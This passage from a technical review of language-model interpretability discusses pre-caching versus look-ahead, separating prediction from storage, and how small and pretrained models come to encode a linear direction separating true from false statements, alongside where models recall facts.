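Rofin and colleagues then asked whether high-$Q$ features explain look-ahead, the finding that a model's state at one position can predict tokens beyond the next. They trained a linear map from the layer 15 state to tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the map used. The more a feature depended on pre-caching, the less the map tended to use it, at every distance they tested. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

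That conclusion fits the small myopia gap in GPT-2, but it applies only to features that linearly predict a particular later word, because the map finds only those. A pre-cached feature can be essential without doing that. For example, $\sin(10\,x_n)$ alone is a poor predictor of any later output until another layer adds it to nine other values. Look-ahead can therefore come mainly from breadcrumbs while the model pre-caches features for other uses, and those uses may explain why the gap grows in larger models. The test also covers only one layer of one model.

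Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that how far ahead a state carries information also depends on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the information shared between the prompt's states and the final state used to generate a token fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a graph, the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. If so, the second step helps to choose the first, and information about it is useful for the earlier prediction too. This result therefore can't distinguish pre-caching from direct learning.

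### Whether the two jobs compete

If a state has to both predict the next token and store what later positions need, the two tasks may interfere with each other. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each task its own position. The researchers inserted an extra token after every input token, and the model made its prediction at the extra token. Later positions could attend to all the input tokens, but only to the extra tokens from the last 64 steps. The input tokens could therefore specialise in storing information.

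The separated models had a lower loss than standard ones at all five sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Much of this improvement comes from the additional computation that the extra tokens allow. A control model with the same extra tokens used them both to make the prediction and to store long-term information, and it lowered the loss by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. The separated models' loss was about 0.02 lower than the control's at every size, so in this comparison, combining the two jobs raised the loss slightly, and the increase didn't grow with scale.

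The advantage over another control, in which later positions could attend to every token of both kinds, did grow, from 0.008 to 0.021. Monea and colleagues trained most of these models only once, but they repeated the comparison with three random seeds at the second-smallest size, and the differences remained.

This competition could help explain why some features fade near the output. In a standard model, the last layer's state is used only to predict the next token, and later positions have few layers left in which to use features stored just below it. If storing a feature reduces next-token accuracy even slightly, training should favour dropping it from the layers near the output first. Monea and colleagues compare whole models, so their experiments don't show in which layers the two jobs conflict. One could test this by giving each job its own stream in only some of the layers and checking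 where the separation lowers the loss.

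## A small model that learns to separate true from false

If false statements tend to appear together, tracking whether a passage is truthful would help a language model predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For instance, a text that has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim next that the Earth is flat. They built a model with one attention layer to find out whether this pattern alone can produce a truth direction, and how the model would compute it.

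### Evidence from real text

The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents with labels recording whether each mentioned event took place. Of 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% did not happen. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs would contain two events that did not happen ($0.0209^2$). Among pairs from the same document, 0.090% did, about twice as many.

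But these labels don't identify false statements. For *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge each event from the text alone. In "The army did not attack", the attack is therefore labelled as an event that did not happen, although the sentence may be true.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues, who compiled the collection, report in *MAVEN* (2020) that the documents come from Wikipedia. False claims should be fairly rare there. A proper test would need fact-checked text. The hypothesis is still plausible, because some authors are more reliable than others.

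### What it is worth to know that a text is truthful

Each training text has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, the truth rate, a text is truthful, meaning both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are drawn at random from the set $A$ of all attributes. True and false texts do not differ in style, so the model can distinguish them only by knowing the facts.

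Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores whether the text is truthful. Its best prediction for the last token gives the correct attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|$ and each wrong one $(1-\rho)/|A|$. When there are many attributes, its average loss approaches

$$-\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

A model that also knows whether the text is truthful has no loss on truthful texts and a loss of $\log|A|$ on the others, which averages to $(1-\rho)\log|A|$. The difference is the binary entropy of the truth rate:

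$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The first term is the gain from truthful texts, where the model can assign all its probability to the correct attribute. The second is the gain from false texts, where it no longer assigns any probability to that attribute.

| Truth rate | Gain from truthful texts (bits) | Gain from false texts (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
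| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99, a gain of 0.08 bits nearly halves the loss on the last token, from about 0.17 to 0.09 bits. The model can get nearly all of this gain by checking the first pair, since a random attribute has only a 1 in 512 chance of matching the correct one.

### How the stored and the observed attribute cancel

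The simplest version of the model has fixed attention, which gives equal weight to every token so far. It has no MLP. Each token has its own input coordinate, $e$, and its own output coordinate, $u$, which holds its score as the next token. Training changes only a matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes through attention. After training, it has roughly this form:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

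Here $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs, and all four coefficients are positive. A subject raises the score of its stored attribute and subtracts its own input coordinate. An attribute adds the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to and lowers its own score. With all coefficients set to 1, the two contributions add up as follows.

| | "France Paris" | "France Rome" |
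|---|---|---|
| From the subject | $-e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}}$ | $-e_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{Paris}}$ |
| From the attribute | $+e_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ | $+e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$ |
| Sum | 0 | $-e_{\text{France}} + e_{\text{Italy}} + u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$ |
| Squared length of the sum | 0 | 4 |

The terms cancel completely when the pair is true, but four terms at right angles to one another remain when it is false. The vector's length therefore distinguishes true pairs from false ones, but a linear probe can't measure length directly.

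Normalisation makes it readable. At the position of the first attribute, the state also contains that token's input coordinate and a coordinate that marks the position, both equal to 1. Attention averages over two tokens, so it halves the sum in the table. Leaving aside some smaller positional terms, the whole state has a squared length of 2 for a true pair and $2 + 4/4 = 3$ for a false one. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases, but after the model divides the state by its length, it becomes $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for the true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for the false one. A probe that reads this coordinate with a threshold of 0.64 separates them. (The published proof seems to omit the halving, which makes its margin too large but does not affect the conclusion.)

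Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, no linear classifier in their model can separate true from false pairs at the first attribute, whatever the coefficients. The true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same subjects and attributes as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Before normalisation, each state is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so the two true states add up to the same total as the two false ones. A linear classifier therefore can't separate them, as in the earlier XOR example. With normalisation, some linear classifier separates true from false pairs whenever the cancellation shortens the state.

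The other theorem shows that when the model predicts the second attribute, the correct answer scores higher than every alternative if the first pair was true, but only ties for the highest score if it was false. With all coefficients again set to 1, Berlin and the leftover Paris both score 0.24 after normalisation when the input is "France Rome Germany". After "France Paris Germany", Berlin scores 0.27 and no other output scores above 0. In this example, the leftover Paris reduces the model's confidence more than the extra length does.

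Cancellation is therefore useful even when every text is true, because it removes an attribute that would otherwise compete with the right one. The fixed-attention model does learn the truth direction at a truth rate of 1. When Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust the attention as well, the model learned to attend only to the current token, and no truth direction formed. So in the more flexible model, comparing the first subject with its attribute helps only if some texts are false.

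### Facts first, truth later

For the main experiments, training adjusted all the weights, including the embeddings. The model still had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and it learned 512 subjects with a truth rate of 0.99. During training, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to its states, using equal numbers of true and false texts.

The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false texts, where that attribute almost never appeared. Only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, did the probes abruptly begin to separate true from false. At about the same time, the model's predictions became less confident after a false first pair. The probes worked only on the normalised state, as in the simpler model.

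The delay probably has two causes. First, the model must learn to recall a fact before it can detect a mismatch with it. Second, most of the gain comes from false texts, and a batch of 128 contains only about 1.3 of them at a truth rate of 0.99. A higher truth rate did postpone the change, although it still occurred at 0.999.

In the fixed-attention model, the part of $W$ that links subjects to their attributes also formed first, and the part that links attributes back to their subjects formed last. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three large training steps are enough to build the whole structure in a further simplified version of the model, two on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second.

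Small transformers with MLPs learned in the same order when trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. They memorised the facts quickly, then began to separate true from false, and finally assigned less probability to the stored answer in false texts. But each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a truth direction learned from workplaces would also apply to languages or capitals.

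### What changes with more layers

With three layers, the model can compute truth at one position and use it at another. In four of five training runs, the first attribute attended to its subject in layer 1, which made truth readable at that position. In layer 2, the model copied the result to the second subject's position, and it remained readable up to the last layer. In other runs with more than one layer, the model compared the first pair directly at the second subject's position, as in the one-layer model.

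In the four runs with copying, the truth signal therefore first appears in layer 1 at the first attribute but in layer 2 at the second subject. The token after the first attribute is a random subject, so the signal doesn't help predict it. The signal is useful only at a later position, like the pre-cached features in the previous section.

The English-trained models had 2, 5 or 9 layers, and by the end of training their last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The separation did not fade before the output, presumably because truth directly affected the next prediction.

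### Tests on pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a large pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, reacts to false context as the hypothesis predicts. They asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones.

They then took a mass-mean truth direction, the kind Marks and Tegmark used, multiplied it by three, and added it to the states at layer 11, where a probe had worked best. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

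These results fit the hypothesis, but the model could also have been continuing the text's pattern of naming the wrong language, without representing truth. The edit also doesn't show that the false sentences lowered the probability of the correct answer through that direction. One could test this by deleting the direction and checking whether the false sentences still lower that probability.

Checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B can be used to test the two phases. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a probe classified the preceding statements as true or false, and how much higher the model's uncertainty was after false statements than after true ones.

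| Training step | Facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues say that this echoes the two phases, with a more gradual second phase. The numbers support that only weakly. By step 20,000, recall had reached about three-quarters of its final value, and the probe had made about three-quarters of its total gain over chance. The two rose almost together, without the long delay seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a large model keeps meeting new facts throughout training. If so, the model could still learn to recall each fact first and encode its truth later, but averaging over all facts would hide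 that order.

A truth feature may also fail to guide a model's answers consistently. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed checkpoints of OLMo3, a model with public training data, examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models repeatedly switched between judging by what is true and what sounds true, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. The test measures only answers, so a truth direction might persist inside the model while its influence on those answers varies.

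The role of normalisation also seems to differ in large models. In Pythia-6.9B, the truth signal grew gradually over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates it. Large models have MLPs in every layer, which can supply the nonlinear step instead. Large models do, however, use the length of the state to control confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that some neurons in the last MLP do this by changing the scale that normalisation applies.

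### True or merely frequent

In all of these training sets, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. If the texts had usually paired France with Rome, the model would have treated "France Rome" as true. The experiment shows how a model could detect whether a statement agrees with what it has learned, but this matches truth only where the training text is mostly right.

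The kind of error in false texts also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced correct attributes at random, while real misconceptions tend to repeat the same error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct answer 50% of the combined probability of the correct and possible wrong answers. When the errors were random, the largest of four models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and differences in answer length caused the small shortfall from 50%.

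The correct answer did prevail over one other false rule, so consistency alone doesn't determine which prevails. But the results suggest that a model could store a widespread, consistent falsehood as a fact, in the same way it stores a truth. The cancellation mechanism would then classify statements that agree with the falsehood as true.

### Where pretrained models recall facts

If a truth feature compares a stored fact with an observed one, its depth depends on where the model recalls facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps:

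1. At the last token of the subject's name, early MLPs add many related attributes to the state.
2. Attention brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

They identified the second and third steps by blocking attention from the last token over a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the greatest effect at somewhat earlier layers. They examined the first step by using the logit lens at the end of the subject's name. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

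Later work broadly confirms that the subject's state becomes important early, but the components responsible differ between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs matter most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention matters more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that MLPs also help to extract the answer in two multilingual models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how several attention heads can contribute to the answer within one model. Some respond to the subject, some to the relation and some to both, and their contributions add up to favour the right attribute.

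Checking a statement may not require all three steps. "Beats Music is owned by Apple" already contains the attribute, Apple, so the model only has to compare it with the information early layers have added at "Beats Music". The truth of a plain statement could then become readable before the layers where the model would extract the attribute to complete an unfinished sentence. This would help explain why probes can read the truth of simple facts by layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

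Some direct evidence suggests that truth features depend on recall. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single truth axis in small language models. The more facts a model could not produce, the further the single axis fell behind the probe.

The small model learns to recall facts before it learns to separate true from false, but this order in training doesn't establish the same order across layers. Its only layer both retrieves the stored attribute and subtracts the observed one, so it can't show why truth becomes readable at middle depth in larger models. The mechanism implies that truth can't become readable until the model has retrieved the relevant fact. If recall happens in early layers, truth could become readable in early or middle layers, but this doesn't explain why it doesn't happen later.

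One could test the link in a single model by finding, for each fact, the layer where the subject's state first contains the right attribute and the layer where a probe can first detect whether the statement is true. If the link holds, the probe should succeed later for facts that the model retrieves later. The late onset for arithmetic fits this prediction.
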